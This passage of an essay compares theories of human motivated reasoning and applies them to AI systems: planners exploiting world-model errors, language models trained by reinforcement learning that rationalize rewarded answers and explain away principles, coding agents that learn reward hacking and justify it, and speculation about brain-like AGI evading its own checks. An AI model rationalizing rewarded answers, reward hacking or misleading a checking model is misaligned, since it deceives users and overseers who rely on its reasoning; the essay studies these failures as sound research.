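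Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, used the order of information to distinguish motivated reasoning from Bayesian updating. A Bayesian should reach the same conclusion whether she learns that her party supports a policy before or after she reads the arguments. If she wants her party to be right, the order matters, because that wish can affect how she reads the arguments only if she already knows her party's position.

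In their first experiment, Americans assessed real ballot propositions. Endorsements from their own party influenced them more than twice as much as a positive argument did, but the endorsements were no more influential when they came first. People were also no better at remembering arguments that suited their party. Many of the usual signs of partisan bias appeared, but sincere trust in their party's judgment could explain all of them.

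The second experiment removed the parties and randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposition. Among those who learned their side only after reading the information, people assigned to argue for the proposition were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than people assigned to argue against it. Among those who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. In analyses they had not planned in advance, Little and Nunnari found some evidence that people paid more attention to information they could use. The effect on memory was too small to distinguish from zero.

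The arguing result fits Byrnes's account well. A person with a case to make has an appealing goal and looks for material that serves it, just as a red team looks for flaws. The first experiment's result is harder for his account to explain, because many people would like their party to be right. Perhaps few of them cared about these propositions. Team Spain's statements directly made the team look good, whereas an argument about a ballot measure makes a party look good only to someone who already knows the party's position and cares whether it is right.

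### Convincing oneself in order to convince others

The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers argued that people deceive themselves because it makes them better at deceiving others. A deliberate liar's manner may give him away, but someone who believes what he is saying has nothing to hide. Rigoli considers this theory compatible with his own. He adds that, according to its supporters, self-deception also helps because people punish a sincere mistake less severely than a lie.

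Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele (2019) provided some of the best evidence for Trivers's theory. People who learned that they could earn money by persuading others they had done well on an intelligence test became more confident that they had done well. Little and Nunnari's arguing experiment also fits the theory. To distinguish it from thought selection, researchers could pay people privately for every supporting argument they found and assure them that nobody would read the list. Their own opinions should hardly change if people deceive themselves in order to persuade others, but should move towards the side they had been working for if an appealing goal is enough.

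The two theories also differ about what the self-deceiver knows. In the version Rigoli summarises, people first assess the facts unconsciously and fairly impartially, and their motives then bias what they consciously believe. The woman with the unopened tax file would therefore unconsciously know something about how much she owes. On Byrnes's account she has no idea, because she never looked. Paying her for a correct guess might distinguish these possibilities, if the payment gave her access to knowledge she had been hiding from herself.

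John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Why Motivated Reasoning?* that the persuasion theory explains too few everyday cases. He describes playing the video game Civilization at 10 p.m., when he knows he should go to bed. He tells himself that this turn isn't a natural stopping point and that half an hour won't matter, though nobody else is there to convince. People also make excuses when an apology would plainly serve them better. The theory better explains his example of a man who arrives hours late to pick up his partner, because the man will defend himself more persuasively if he thinks the delay was justified.

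A supporter of Trivers could answer that habits evolved for dealing with other people may also operate in private, just as people gesture while talking on the phone. This explains the late-night excuses but makes the theory harder to test. The missed apologies are a stronger objection, because in those cases self-deception fails at its supposed purpose. However, a tendency that sometimes fails can still evolve if it helps on average.

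### Two planners in one head

Wentworth thinks motivated reasoning was never useful to our ancestors. He expects human thinking to contain harmful faults because evolution has not had time to remove them all. He argues that humans took off as a species almost as soon as they were clever enough, that their brains were still changing quickly, and that people still differ greatly in cognitive ability without comparable drawbacks for the more able. He infers that motivated reasoning is a side effect of some recent, otherwise useful change.

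His candidate is long-range planning. Other animals have a short-sighted planner that selects whatever will feel good soon. Humans, he suggests, have added a planner that takes into account next week and what other people will think. The older planner still works the same way, but it now finds thoughts that lead the newer one to choose the same action. For example, thinking "This turn isn't a natural stopping point" leads him to play Civilization for another half hour.

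Byrnes replied that motivated reasoning needs no special explanation, just as humans did not have to evolve an inability to fly. He thinks humans and other mammals plan by searching for thoughts that seem good, and that such a search will naturally find the strategy of not thinking about unpleasant possibilities. He sees no elegant way to fix this without replacing the whole algorithm, for which there may be no working alternative. The exchange took place after December 2023, because Byrnes linked to his post on beliefs, and probably after May 2024, because another participant quoted Google's AI Overviews, which launched that month.

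The comparison with flying assumes part of what Byrnes has to show. Motivated reasoning is the default only if brains select thoughts by how good they seem, and even then, evolution could have strengthened or weakened it. But the reply does identify a weakness in Wentworth's argument. He assumes that motivated reasoning is recent without showing that other mammals lack it. Byrnes asked how anyone could tell whether a dog or a mouse ever reasons this way.

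Researchers could test this by teaching monkeys that a symbol shows how much juice is coming. They could then give each monkey a vague hint about the amount and let it choose whether to look at the symbol, although looking wouldn't change the amount. If monkeys tended to look away after bad hints, and then behaved as though they expected more juice than the hints justified, the result would cast serious doubt on Wentworth's timing. He says that widespread motivated reasoning among mammals would be much better evidence that it is adaptive. Byrnes could take the same result as a sign only that the flaw is old.

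Another commenter pointed out that gamblers overestimate the chance that their next lottery ticket will win, and competitors overestimate their own chances, though neither seems to gain anything in the short term unless the belief itself is the benefit. If two planners cause wishful thinking, it should occur mostly when a present temptation conflicts with a longer-term aim. Thought selection also predicts wishful beliefs when there is no temptation, such as when a man persuades himself that a distant relative will recover.

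A single valence signal could also explain why someone keeps playing Civilization at ten o'clock, without the need for two planners. If the signal discounts future rewards steeply, as Ainslie describes, another turn would be more appealing than sleep, and thoughts about tomorrow's tiredness would be easy to drop.

### What can be true together

Trivers tries to explain why evolution would favour self-deception, while Byrnes describes how a brain might produce it, so both could be right. Byrnes concedes that the persuasion theory is probably true to some extent, and natural selection could have built on an existing flaw. His two routes from valence to belief can also operate in the same person. For example, liking a singer can make a fan think she is talented and then lead the fan to read only good reviews. Differing priors are compatible with every other explanation, since people do know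 different things. Coherence could determine how people interpret the evidence after thought selection has influenced which evidence they see.

These explanations conflict on a few narrow points. Wentworth disagrees with Trivers about whether self-deception helped our ancestors, and with Byrnes about whether it is recent. Rigoli's model excludes the effect of mere hope that Caplin and Leahy's formula includes. If wishes change beliefs directly, as in the economic models, thought selection could still happen, but Byrnes would be wrong that the world-model learns only from prediction errors.

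To address that last conflict, researchers could randomly assign participants to teams, give half of the participants a fixed set of evidence to work through item by item, and let the other half choose which items to consider from the same set. Thought selection predicts a much larger bias among those who choose. A bias of the same size in both groups would favour the halo effect or the economic models.

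| Explanation | When wishful thinking should be strongest | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Thought selection | People control what they look at and rarely learn that they were wrong | People prefer congenial reading; knowing which side they must argue biases them more |
| Feelings as evidence | People like the thing they are judging and have to answer quickly | Ratings of technologies fit, though some people may have misread the questions |
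| Beliefs chosen for pleasure | The evidence is ambiguous and mistakes are cheap | Ambiguity increased the bias about shocks; paying for accuracy reduced it only sometimes |
| Beliefs as bets | Holding the belief pays, whatever the person hopes | The orchard experiment fits, but participants had a reason to exaggerate |
| Different priors | Never; differences come from prior knowledge | Fits the party endorsements; cannot explain the effect of random teams |
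| Coherence | People already lean one way, even towards bad news | Random teams do not separate it from the other explanations |
| Persuading others | There is an audience to convince | Expecting to persuade others increased confidence; private excuses count against it |
| Two planners | A temptation conflicts with a long-term aim | Everyday examples only |

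## Artificial agents that search by predicted reward

The explanations of wishful thinking are hard to tell apart in people, partly because nobody can list the thoughts a person considered and dropped. With an artificial agent, researchers can record every plan it considers, the outcome it predicts for each, and what happens when it carries one out. A program that steers a simulated robot also has no reputation to protect. If it still overestimates how well its plans will turn out, then searching by predicted reward can cause overoptimism without the social motives that Trivers describes. It would remain an open question whether brains search in the same way.

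### Plans that work only in the model

An agent with a learned world-model can practise inside the model's predictions, which is often faster and safer than practising in the real world. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) tried this with a version of the video game Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs and earns a point for each time step survived, up to about 2,100. They recorded 10,000 games of random play and used them to train neural networks to predict what would happen next. A much smaller network, the controller, then learned to play using only those predictions.

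In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the imagined monsters from shooting or put out fireballs as they formed. Neither trick works in the real game. Both exploited mistakes in the world-model and earned points just as dodging did.

Ha and Schmidhuber varied how random the learned game was. At the least random setting, the controller averaged 2,086 points in the learned game but only 193 in the real one, where random play earns 210. At a much more random setting, it averaged 918 points in the learned game and 1,092 in the real one.

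Search contributed little to the fall from 2,086 to 193. At that setting, the imagined monsters never fired, whatever the controller did. Almost any way of playing would have earned a full score, so the controller had nothing to learn from. The vanishing fireballs are a better example of a plan that works only in the imagination, because the controller had to find the moves that made them vanish.

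Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the effect of the search itself. They ran standard planners on world-models that other researchers had released. In one task, the agent has to get through a door between two rooms. The planner tries 300 sequences of actions, keeps the 30 whose predicted outcomes come closest to the goal, and generates new sequences that resemble those. It normally does this for 30 rounds. Tian and colleagues tested the planner's current plan after every round by carrying it out.

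After 11 rounds, the plan worked on 56% of the problems. After 30 rounds it worked on 39%, and after 60 rounds on 28%, although the predicted outcome kept improving. Within 30 rounds, the planner found a working plan for 122 of the 148 problems, but on 64 of these it finished with a plan that failed. In all 61 cases where the researchers could compare the predictions, the failing plan had a better predicted outcome than the working plan it had replaced.

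The optimizer's curse alone would not normally cause this, because it inflates expectations without making the choice worse. Here, searching longer led to worse results because a growing share of the most attractive predictions were wrong. In the two-room task, these errors arose because some position labels in the training data did not match the images, and the search found plans that exploited the mismatch.

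Not every planner has this problem. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world-model, task and planner. Seven of them lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%.

On the two-room task, the model's predicted outcomes were hardly better than a coin toss at separating failing plans from working ones. Tian and colleagues therefore trained a small separate network to infer the agent's actions from pairs of successive predicted scenes, and the planner penalised plans whose actions did not match. This check improved the results, with 76% of plans working after the full 30 rounds. The investor who pictures his friend's restaurant full of diners could similarly ask what would have to happen between opening night and that scene, then compare the answer with the actual business plan.

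*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a more general reason to expect such mistakes. It calls a world-model exploitable if it ranks one way of behaving above another when the other is actually better. It proves that if an agent can choose from a wide enough range of behaviour, a world-model must be exploitable unless it ranks all behaviour correctly or treats all of it as equally good. However, a wrong ranking need not be optimistic. A model that values two plans at 5 and 4 when they are really worth 6 and 7 ranks them in the wrong order but underrates both. The proof also doesn't show that a particular search will find the plans that the model misjudges.

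The same paper derives a limit on how far ahead an agent can plan while keeping such errors small. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found little difference between predicted and actual rewards on a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, and suggests this is because the agent looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step. This is similar to Byrnes's explanation of why people rarely fool themselves about umbrellas, in that feedback from the world corrects each mistake before it can grow.

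*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared several planners and found that all were too optimistic by about the same amount. A planner that combined sampling with a more directed search was not clearly worse than one that only sampled. The paper attributes the shared optimism to a value function fitted to better-than-average outcomes. An agent can therefore be too optimistic for reasons unrelated to how hard it searches.

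Training data can have the same effect. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a robot that tried and failed to lift a milk carton. Given the same attempt, a world-model generated a video of the robot lifting the carton cleanly, probably because most of the attempts in its training data had succeeded. *DreamTrue* (2026) also found that world-models showed failed grasps as successful. Adding failures to the training data helps, but it can make a model predict success less often without making it much better at telling successes from failures. In *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), new examples of failure reduced optimism by 12.4 percentage points but also lowered the model's predictions for actions that do succeed.

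These robots resemble the woman who read 13 articles in favour of her belief and seven against it, because in both cases a biased sample leads to a prediction that is too favourable. But the robots did not choose their training data, so they illustrate only the second half of Byrnes's account, in which biased evidence leads to a false belief. An agent that gathered its own data could illustrate the first half too, if it learned to avoid situations that lower its predictions of reward. Ha and Schmidhuber suggest training an agent to do nearly the opposite, by rewarding it for visiting places where its world-model predicts badly.

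Learning from imagined events is still useful, even though imagined successes can mislead a robot's controller. *HaWMPO* (2026) trained the controller inside a world-model and raised its average success rate on a set of simulated robot tasks from 48.7% to 63.7%.

The planner in the two-room task is the artificial example closest to Byrnes's keep-or-drop rule. Its world-model was not trained by reward, but the planner kept whichever plans looked best, some of which looked good only because the model was wrong. The main difference is that a person can learn from a failed plan, whereas these world-models stayed fixed throughout the experiment.

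### Inferring a plan from success

Some planning methods assume that things went well and infer what the agent probably did. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains that this works when each action has only one possible outcome. When outcomes depend partly on chance, the method also infers that the agent was lucky.

Suppose a lottery ticket wins one time in 1,000. Winning is worth +10, losing is worth −1 because of the price of the ticket, and not buying one is worth 0. The expected value of buying the ticket is 0.001 × 10 + 0.999 × −1, or about −0.99, so the agent should not buy it.

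In the method Levine describes, assuming success means multiplying the probability of each course of events by e raised to the power of its reward. If the agent was equally likely to buy or not buy beforehand, the weights are:

buy and win: 0.001 × e¹⁰ ≈ 22.0

buy and lose: 0.999 × e⁻¹ ≈ 0.4

don't buy: 1 × e⁰ = 1

The agent now favors buying the ticket over not buying it by 22.4 to 1. If it buys, it puts its chance of winning at 22.0 ÷ 22.4, or 98%, because the one very good outcome outweighs the 999 bad ones. Levine explains that the agent in effect assumes it has some control over the draw.

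His remedy is to hold the world's dynamics fixed, so that assuming success can change only what the agent does. The chance of winning then stays at one in 1,000, and the agent values the ticket at its ordinary average of −0.99. The odds of buying fall to e⁻⁰·⁹⁹, or about 0.37 to 1. The agent still buys a ticket 27% of the time because this method deliberately keeps some randomness in its choices. If every reward were ten times as large, it would buy a ticket about once in 20,000 choices.

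A similar error can occur when an agent learns from records of other people's behaviour. A Decision Transformer is a neural network that learns from such records and then, given a target score, predicts the action that would lead to it. Paster (2022) points out in *You Can't Count on Luck* that a high score in the records may have been luck. For example, if everyone who scored +10 had bought a lottery ticket, a network given a target of +10 will recommend buying one. More records won't help, because they will show the same pattern. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simple gambling task in which a Decision Transformer chooses the gamble over a safe option that is better, even with unlimited data.

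Paster solves this by grouping similar records and using each group's average score. The ticket buyers, as a group, then score −0.99. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) instead weights whole strategies by their average reward. Both methods prevent a lucky result from making a bad choice look good.

The agent that puts its chance of winning at 98% resembles a wishful thinker more directly than the planner in the two-room task does, because it gives an outcome a higher probability when it values that outcome more. The calculation has the same form as Caplin and Leahy's formula, in which a wish multiplies the odds. Here the odds of winning are multiplied by e¹¹ (about 60,000), rising from 1:999 to about 60:1.

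A commenter on *Why Motivated Reasoning?* suggests that human brains plan in roughly this way but sometimes misjudge what they can control. Wentworth is playing Civilization late at night and wants both to keep playing and to feel fresh tomorrow. He can have both only if staying up won't make him tired. If his brain treats the link between staying up and tiredness as something it can adjust, it will conclude that he'll be fine. The commenter calls the idea "kinda vibesy" and offers no experiment. If people do this, the effect must usually be far weaker than in the lottery example, since hardly anyone who buys a ticket is 98% sure of winning.

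Like the economic models, the suggestion lets a wish change a prediction directly, which conflicts with Byrnes's account. Researchers could give people the same list of facts about sleep and have them work through every item. Some would then choose their own bedtime, while others would be assigned one. If people confuse what they want with what they control, those still choosing should expect less tiredness from the same late night than those assigned it. Byrnes would expect a much smaller difference, since everyone would have considered the same facts.

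### Reasoning that defends a rewarded answer

Language models often write out their reasoning before answering. Developers may use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more likely. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) studied what happens to the written reasoning when a model's instructions conflict with the behavior that was rewarded in training.

The experiments used Llama 3 8B Instruct, a fairly small model, in five settings. In two, the model advised people choosing between a payment now and a larger one later. It earned reward for recommending the earlier payment in one setting and the later payment in the other. In another two, it advised people choosing between safe and risky options, and earned reward for recommending the safe option in one and the risky option in the other. In the fifth, it earned reward for complying with harmful requests.

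The model wrote 16 responses to each training question. Howe and Carroll kept the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones and trained the model to produce more responses like the best and fewer like the worst. They went through the 230 to 238 questions in each setting ten times. In the payment and risk settings, a response's score depended on its recommendation and on whether it was correctly formatted, so good reasoning did not itself raise the score.

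They then tested the models on about 60 new questions per setting, with principles that called for the opposite of the rewarded behaviour. As training progressed, the models followed the principles less often and increasingly wrote reasoning that twisted them to fit the rewarded answer. For example, one response recommended the immediate payment despite a principle favouring long-term benefit, and played down the later payment by saying "I may not even need it in a year". Another argued that a racist essay would be good for society because it would anger people and so draw attention to racism.

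Howe and Carroll had a more capable model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rate the reasoning from 1 for fully genuine to 5 for fully motivated. To check these ratings, one of the researchers scored 50 examples from one setting. The two scores were identical in 27 cases and within a point of each other in 46. That is reasonably good agreement, though the researcher was not an independent rater. They also ran each experiment only once, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between runs. Motivated reasoning can also persuade a smaller model used to check for violations.

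The wording of the test may have encouraged excuses. In the payment and risk settings, the main version asked the model what it thought the right answer was before it worked through the principles. When Howe and Carroll instead told the model to follow the principles, it usually obeyed more often, but its obedience still declined during training in most settings, so the wording doesn't seem to be the whole explanation.

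The excuses closely resemble Wentworth's reasons for playing another turn, but they may have a different cause. In Byrnes's account, people learn from reward which thoughts to keep. Training in the payment settings included no opposing principles, so the models did not earn reward for explaining such principles away. Plausibly, training made one answer very likely, and the models then produced the kind of text people write when they have to reconcile an awkward principle with a conclusion they have already reached.

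A later experiment found similar excuses in other models. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trained four language models on coding tasks. All four learned reward hacking, or earning reward through a loophole instead of doing the task properly. Telling them not to do this reduced it but did not prevent it. One model's written reasoning correctly identified a trick as reward hacking, then justified using it as a way to prevent reward hacking.

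### False predictions and false excuses

In the two-room task, the planner's world-model falsely predicts that the agent will reach the goal, when the agent actually ends up on the wrong side of the wall. The same world-model may predict ordinary plans well, just as the investor may know how often restaurants fail and still overrate his friend's. The lottery agent's mistake is also limited to planning. Its world-model still contains the correct odds of one in 1,000, and the 98% appears only when the agent assumes success. Whether either mistake counts as a false belief depends partly on whether a belief has to persist when the agent isn't planning.

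A language model's excuse is harder to interpret, because the text may not match the process that produced the answer. Howe and Carroll distinguish motivated reasoning from reasoning that misreports how a model reached its answer. A model could accurately write out a biased line of reasoning, or it could reach an answer some other way and write a justification that played no part in producing it. Their experiments do not establish which happened.

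Researchers have looked for evidence inside language models using probes, simple classifiers that read information from a model's internal activity. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) fitted a probe before reinforcement learning and left it unchanged. Training led some models to give the same verdict regardless of the truth, but the probe could still read the truth from their internal activity. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026), which did not specifically study reinforcement learning, found that before a model had written any reasoning, probes could often predict whether it would rationalise a hinted answer.

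A probe can show that a model contains information without showing that the model uses it. The models might also be indifferent to the truth, an effect that *Machine Bullshit* (2025) attributes to training language models on human preferences. Still, a model that contains the right answer but states the wrong one is closer to Trivers's self-deceiver, who unconsciously knows the facts, than to the woman in Byrnes's account who never opened her tax file.

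Howe and Carroll's payment questions make this difficult to test, because there is often no correct answer to whether someone should take money now or later. Researchers could instead ask the models for predictions, such as how likely a stranger is to need the money in a year, and check the answers against survey data. If a model trained to recommend the earlier payment predicted accurately but still wrote that the money might not be needed, only its excuse would be false. If its predictions had shifted too, training would have affected more than the excuses.

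## Whether brain-like AGI would share the flaw

Byrnes expects that someone will eventually build an AGI that learns and makes decisions the way he thinks the brain does. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he points out that people invented language, science and technology from scratch, which he attributes to algorithms in the human brain. A brain-like AGI would use the same algorithms, but it would not have to simulate individual neurons, copy anyone's brain or have human desires. He expects it to have more in common with MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans its moves in games using a learned model, than with the language models behind today's chatbots.

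Nobody has built a brain-like AGI, so any claim about its biases is a prediction. Byrnes (2026), in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, guesses that a superintelligent one is 5 to 25 years away, though he accepts it could come sooner or later. He says current language models fall far short of what people can do unaided, such as founding a company and growing it over several years to $1 billion in annual revenue.

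### From brain to program

Byrnes describes most of the artificial parts in *The technical alignment problem*, which he last revised in January 2026.

| Part of the human mechanism | Counterpart in a brain-like AGI | What shapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Innate circuits for such things as pain and food | Reward function | Programmers write it |
| World-model | Learned world-model, which also proposes thoughts | Errors in predicting incoming data |
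| Value function | Learned critic, which rates each thought | Past rewards |
| Voluntary attention and movement | Choosing what to read, test or think about | The valence of the options |

In the last row, desires could start to influence beliefs. Byrnes imagines an AGI that can open a particular book at a particular passage. It could therefore do what he did with the stories about violent socialists, and its world-model would learn from whatever it chose to read.

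An AGI might also lack some of the things that make people face bad news. If Byrnes is right that anxiety forces a worried parent to keep thinking about disasters, an AGI without anxiety would have one less reason to think about them. An AGI might lose its curiosity too. Byrnes thinks programmers may have to give an AGI an innate curiosity drive while it is learning, but he considers this dangerous, because an AGI curious enough about the digits of π might cover the Earth with computers to calculate more of them. He suggests turning the drive off once the AGI is intelligent enough to do without it. That might make wishful thinking worse, since curiosity would have given the AGI a reason to look at surprising evidence even when it was unwelcome.

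### Byrnes's dilemma

In a footnote to *Valence & Beliefs*, Byrnes gives an argument that he considers "pretty watertight". It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI either can use its full intelligence and motivation to direct its own thinking and choose what to learn, or it cannot.
2. If it can, its desires will bias its beliefs to some extent.
3. If it cannot, it will never realistically do innovative science as well as people do.
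4. Any AI that does innovative science at a human level will therefore be somewhat prone to motivated reasoning.

He gives the language model GPT-4 and AIXItl as examples of AIs that cannot direct their own thinking. AIXItl is a theoretical agent that searches through every program up to a certain length. He thinks someone could build an AGI whose desires don't affect its beliefs, but only by making it less competent or slower to learn.

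The second premise needs more than the ability to choose evidence. Suppose an AGI thinks a bridge design has a 50% chance of being sound. It can run a test that 90% of sound designs pass, along with 30% of unsound ones. The design then has a 60% chance of passing, which would raise the AGI's estimate to 75%, and a 40% chance of failing, which would lower it to 12.5%. On average, its estimate after the test is:

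0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 12.5% = 50%

If the AGI interprets results correctly, it cannot expect any test to make it more optimistic. It could refuse to run a test, but it would still know that it was unsure. Choosing evidence leads to false beliefs only if the AGI misjudges what the evidence shows, as the woman did when she read 13 favourable articles and forgot that she had picked them herself.

Correcting for such choices takes further thought, and no practical system can think everything through. If desires also influence which corrections the AGI makes, the second premise is plausible. But the size of the bias would depend on how well the AGI keeps track of its own choices. Unlike people, a program can keep a complete record of what it searched for and what it ignored.

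In the comments on *Valence & Beliefs*, Charlie Steiner also doubted that the bias was fundamental. He argued that an AI might adjust how it evaluates thoughts to suit the situation. It could count the thought of a widget failing as bad while planning, but as good while looking for flaws, as a red team does.

Byrnes guessed, with low confidence, that this wouldn't work. He was not sure that planning and looking for flaws are separate activities, since a good designer may do both at once. An intelligent agent also has to decide how much time to spend on each, so it needs to compare their value in "the same currency". He thought an AI could handle this better with flexible habits learned from experience than with a switch that programmers wrote in advance. His reply makes the switch less attractive, but it doesn't show that a partial separation would be useless. A red team still finds flaws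 even though its organisation has to decide how much time to give it.

### Where reasoning models fall

GPT-4 was a reasonable example of the second kind of AI in 2023. Reasoning models, which write out long trains of thought before they answer, are harder to classify because they seem to direct their own thinking. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In Liron's *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, recorded in early 2026, Byrnes said that this training can teach a model to notice that it is on the wrong track and try one strategy after another.

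He nevertheless describes the reinforcement learning as a sprinkling on top of imitation. *Foom & Doom 2* estimates that 99% of a language model's competence comes from imitating text, and illustrates this with made-up numbers for a difficult mathematical proof. Before training, a model might have a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of producing the proof. Learning to predict text raises this to 0.1%, training on feedback from people or other AIs to 1%, and reinforcement learning on checkable problems to 30%.

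Predicting text multiplies the chance by 10⁴⁷, and everything afterwards multiplies it by 300. On a logarithmic scale, prediction accounts for 47 ÷ 49.5, or about 95% of the improvement. This is less than 99%, but it supports Byrnes's general point. It doesn't settle where reasoning models belong, because the dilemma depends on whether an AI can direct its own thinking, not on where most of its ability came from. If a model goes from 1% to 30% by learning to abandon bad approaches, it has learned to direct its thinking, at least a little. Byrnes also says his estimate may stop being true if developers use much more reinforcement learning.

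Byrnes argues that language models still cannot learn deeply enough from new ideas. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* explains that most current systems remember nothing from one conversation to the next. In the comments on *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), Byrnes proposes training a language model on text with all linear algebra removed, then giving it linear algebra textbooks to read. He predicts that it could not build on the textbooks, however many notes it wrote to itself, because it would have to make sense of the books and notes again for each new word. A person would gradually understand the concepts because her brain changes as she studies.

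Nobody has run this experiment. One commenter replied that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write notes that it can easily understand, and that AI research may not require many new concepts. Byrnes also wrote in March 2026 that mathematicians seem to agree that language models, despite impressive achievements, have not come up with useful new conceptual frameworks. The models have kept producing new mathematics since then, so his summary may be out of date.

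Whether their results refute the third premise depends on what counts as innovative. Most people would call a proof of an open conjecture innovative even if it used only existing concepts. If such a proof counts, and reasoning models cannot direct their own thinking, the premise is false. Byrnes could reply that the models can direct their thinking, but then they should be prone to motivated reasoning. The excuses that Howe and Carroll found after reinforcement learning fit that prediction, though they may have another cause. Byrnes could instead say that only new concepts count as innovative, which would keep the premise true but exclude a great deal of useful science from it.

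The first premise is also too simple, because an AI can direct its thinking to some extent without using its "full" intelligence to do so. A weaker version of the argument allows for this by claiming that the more an AI directs its own thinking, the more innovative it can be and the more its desires can bias it. But innovation and bias need not increase at the same rate. An AI might become a very good mathematician with little self-direction, especially if a separate program checks its proofs and rejects the invalid ones, however appealing the AI finds them.

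### Whether an AGI would correct itself

Byrnes thinks the flaw might not matter too much. He suggests, partly as a joke, sending AGIs to classes at the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches people to reason better, and having them read *The Scout Mindset*, a book about wanting to see things as they are. In his view, nobody would need to make them do this, because a sufficiently smart AGI would recognise that accurate beliefs are useful and would look for this kind of advice or work it out for itself. Over time, it would learn many habits that compensate for its biases.

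This is plausible where mistakes have quick consequences, as with packing an umbrella, but less so for long-range plans. Suppose an AGI gives each of its plans a 90% chance of success, but only 70% of them succeed. If it completes ten plans a day, it will have strong evidence of the problem within a week. If it starts ten plans together and each takes five years, it has to wait five years for any evidence. Even then, there is about a 15% chance that nine or more will succeed, which would give it no reason to doubt its estimates.

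Byrnes points out in *The technical alignment problem* that a critic is most likely to be wrong about thoughts unlike any it has encountered before, and that coming up with such thoughts is the essence of intelligence. An AGI may therefore misjudge its most original plans the most.

Byrnes himself observes that people can be very good at inventing things or founding companies while holding confident and mistaken opinions about religion or politics. An AGI could similarly learn to judge circuit designs accurately without learning to judge what its plans will do to human society over the next century.

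A brain-like AGI would also have to decide when to check its beliefs, using estimates that may themselves be too optimistic. Suppose a flaw in a plan would lose the AGI 100 units of value, and a check that would certainly find the flaw would use up 10. If the chance of a flaw is really 30%, the check prevents an average loss of 0.3 × 100 = 30 units, so it is worth doing. But an overconfident AGI that puts the chance at 5% expects the check to prevent a loss of only 5 units, so it skips the check that could have exposed its overconfidence.

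A fixed habit of checking would avoid this calculation, but checking everything would take too long, so the AGI would still have to choose what to check. It could instead ask a copy of itself to look for flaws and reward the copy for finding them. Byrnes is sceptical of a related proposal, AI Safety via Debate, in which two copies of an AGI argue opposite sides of a question and earn reward for winning. He worries that one copy could hack the other, or that they could cooperate to hack the judge. These worries are about copies that cheat, and a copy that simply liked finding flaws could still catch honest mistakes if the original paid attention to it.

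### Rewarding good forecasts

Carl Shulman, another commenter on *Valence & Beliefs*, suggested building AIs with almost no innate drive except to do well in forecasting tournaments or prediction markets. These AIs would also learn to model their incoming data, as language models do. Alternatively, developers could identify the habits of reasoning that lead to good predictions, train classifiers to recognise them, and reward AIs for reasoning that way. Shulman thought this would make it harder for an AI to believe or defend something false, even under pressure to do so.

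Byrnes first asked whether the problem was worth solving. He thought that, since capable people are often wrong, developers could build very capable AIs without solving it, and so might not solve it in the normal course of their work. He also thought leaving it unsolved would be dangerous, though less dangerous than failing to give an AI good motives.

He called rewarding good forecasts "a perfectly good idea", but did not want it to be the only motivation of the kind of AGI he expects. He thought the classifiers might be unnecessary, because a critic trained on forecasting would already learn to favour reasoning that predicts well. He also suggested adjusting the critic so that the AGI would be excited to read *The Scout Mindset*, much as people are keen to read a book recommended by someone they admire.

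If accuracy is only one motive among several, the others can outweigh it. Suppose an AGI pays a penalty equal to the square of its forecasting error. When an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 90% costs:

0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25

A forecast of 70% incurs a penalty of 0.21, so accuracy reduces the penalty, but only by 0.04. If the event is the success of the AGI's favourite project, and admitting doubt would bring other penalties greater than 0.04, the AGI still has a reason to avoid thinking about what could go wrong. Shulman's version removes these competing motives. But an agent that cared only about forecasting could also improve its score by making the world easier to predict.

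### Agents built from language models

Seth Herd expects language-model agents (programs that repeatedly prompt a language model to carry out a task) to show less motivated reasoning than people. He doubts that they will choose what to do by roughly estimating the value of each option, as he and Byrnes think people do. They also lack pride, shame and competitiveness, which he considers strong causes of motivated reasoning in people. He still expects some bias, because the models learned from text written by people, who often engage in motivated reasoning. Training on human approval also makes the models flatter their users. Herd considers this the nearest equivalent to human motivated reasoning, except that it favours what the people giving feedback wanted to hear.

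He thinks programmers could reduce the bias with a script. Before an important decision, the script would instruct the agent to spend as much effort looking for evidence against its favoured conclusion as it spent looking for evidence to support it. People can give themselves the same instruction, but they have to care enough to make it a habit, whereas a script can run every time.

In the same discussion, someone asked what would happen if developers trained the whole agent, including the script, to complete tasks. The questioner argued that training would tend to remove checks that lowered the agent's score, and that checks that raised it should have developed without a script. Herd was not sure that developers would train the whole system. He expected the script to call for extra checks only when a correct answer mattered, so the checks would not reduce performance much.

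Herd based his forecast on how language-model agents work, not on measurements. Howe and Carroll's experiments do not test it, because they did not compare the model with people. If developers rely more heavily on reinforcement learning, these agents may come to resemble the brain-like systems Byrnes has in mind, which would weaken Herd's reason for expecting less bias.

### What the flaw could do

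Researchers have observed existing planners choosing plans because of errors in their world-models, and existing language models rationalizing rewarded answers. Claims about the dangers of wishful thinking in an AGI are extrapolated from those results and from theories about people.

The simplest danger is that wishful thinking leads an AGI to make a bad plan. Byrnes warns that an AI might sincerely want a good future and still do something catastrophic by accident. For example, an AGI might engineer a microbe to eat the plastic in the oceans and expect it to die out once the plastic was gone. If the AGI found the thought of the microbe surviving unappealing, it might not look hard enough for ways that could happen. Better motives would not help, because the AGI already wants the right thing.

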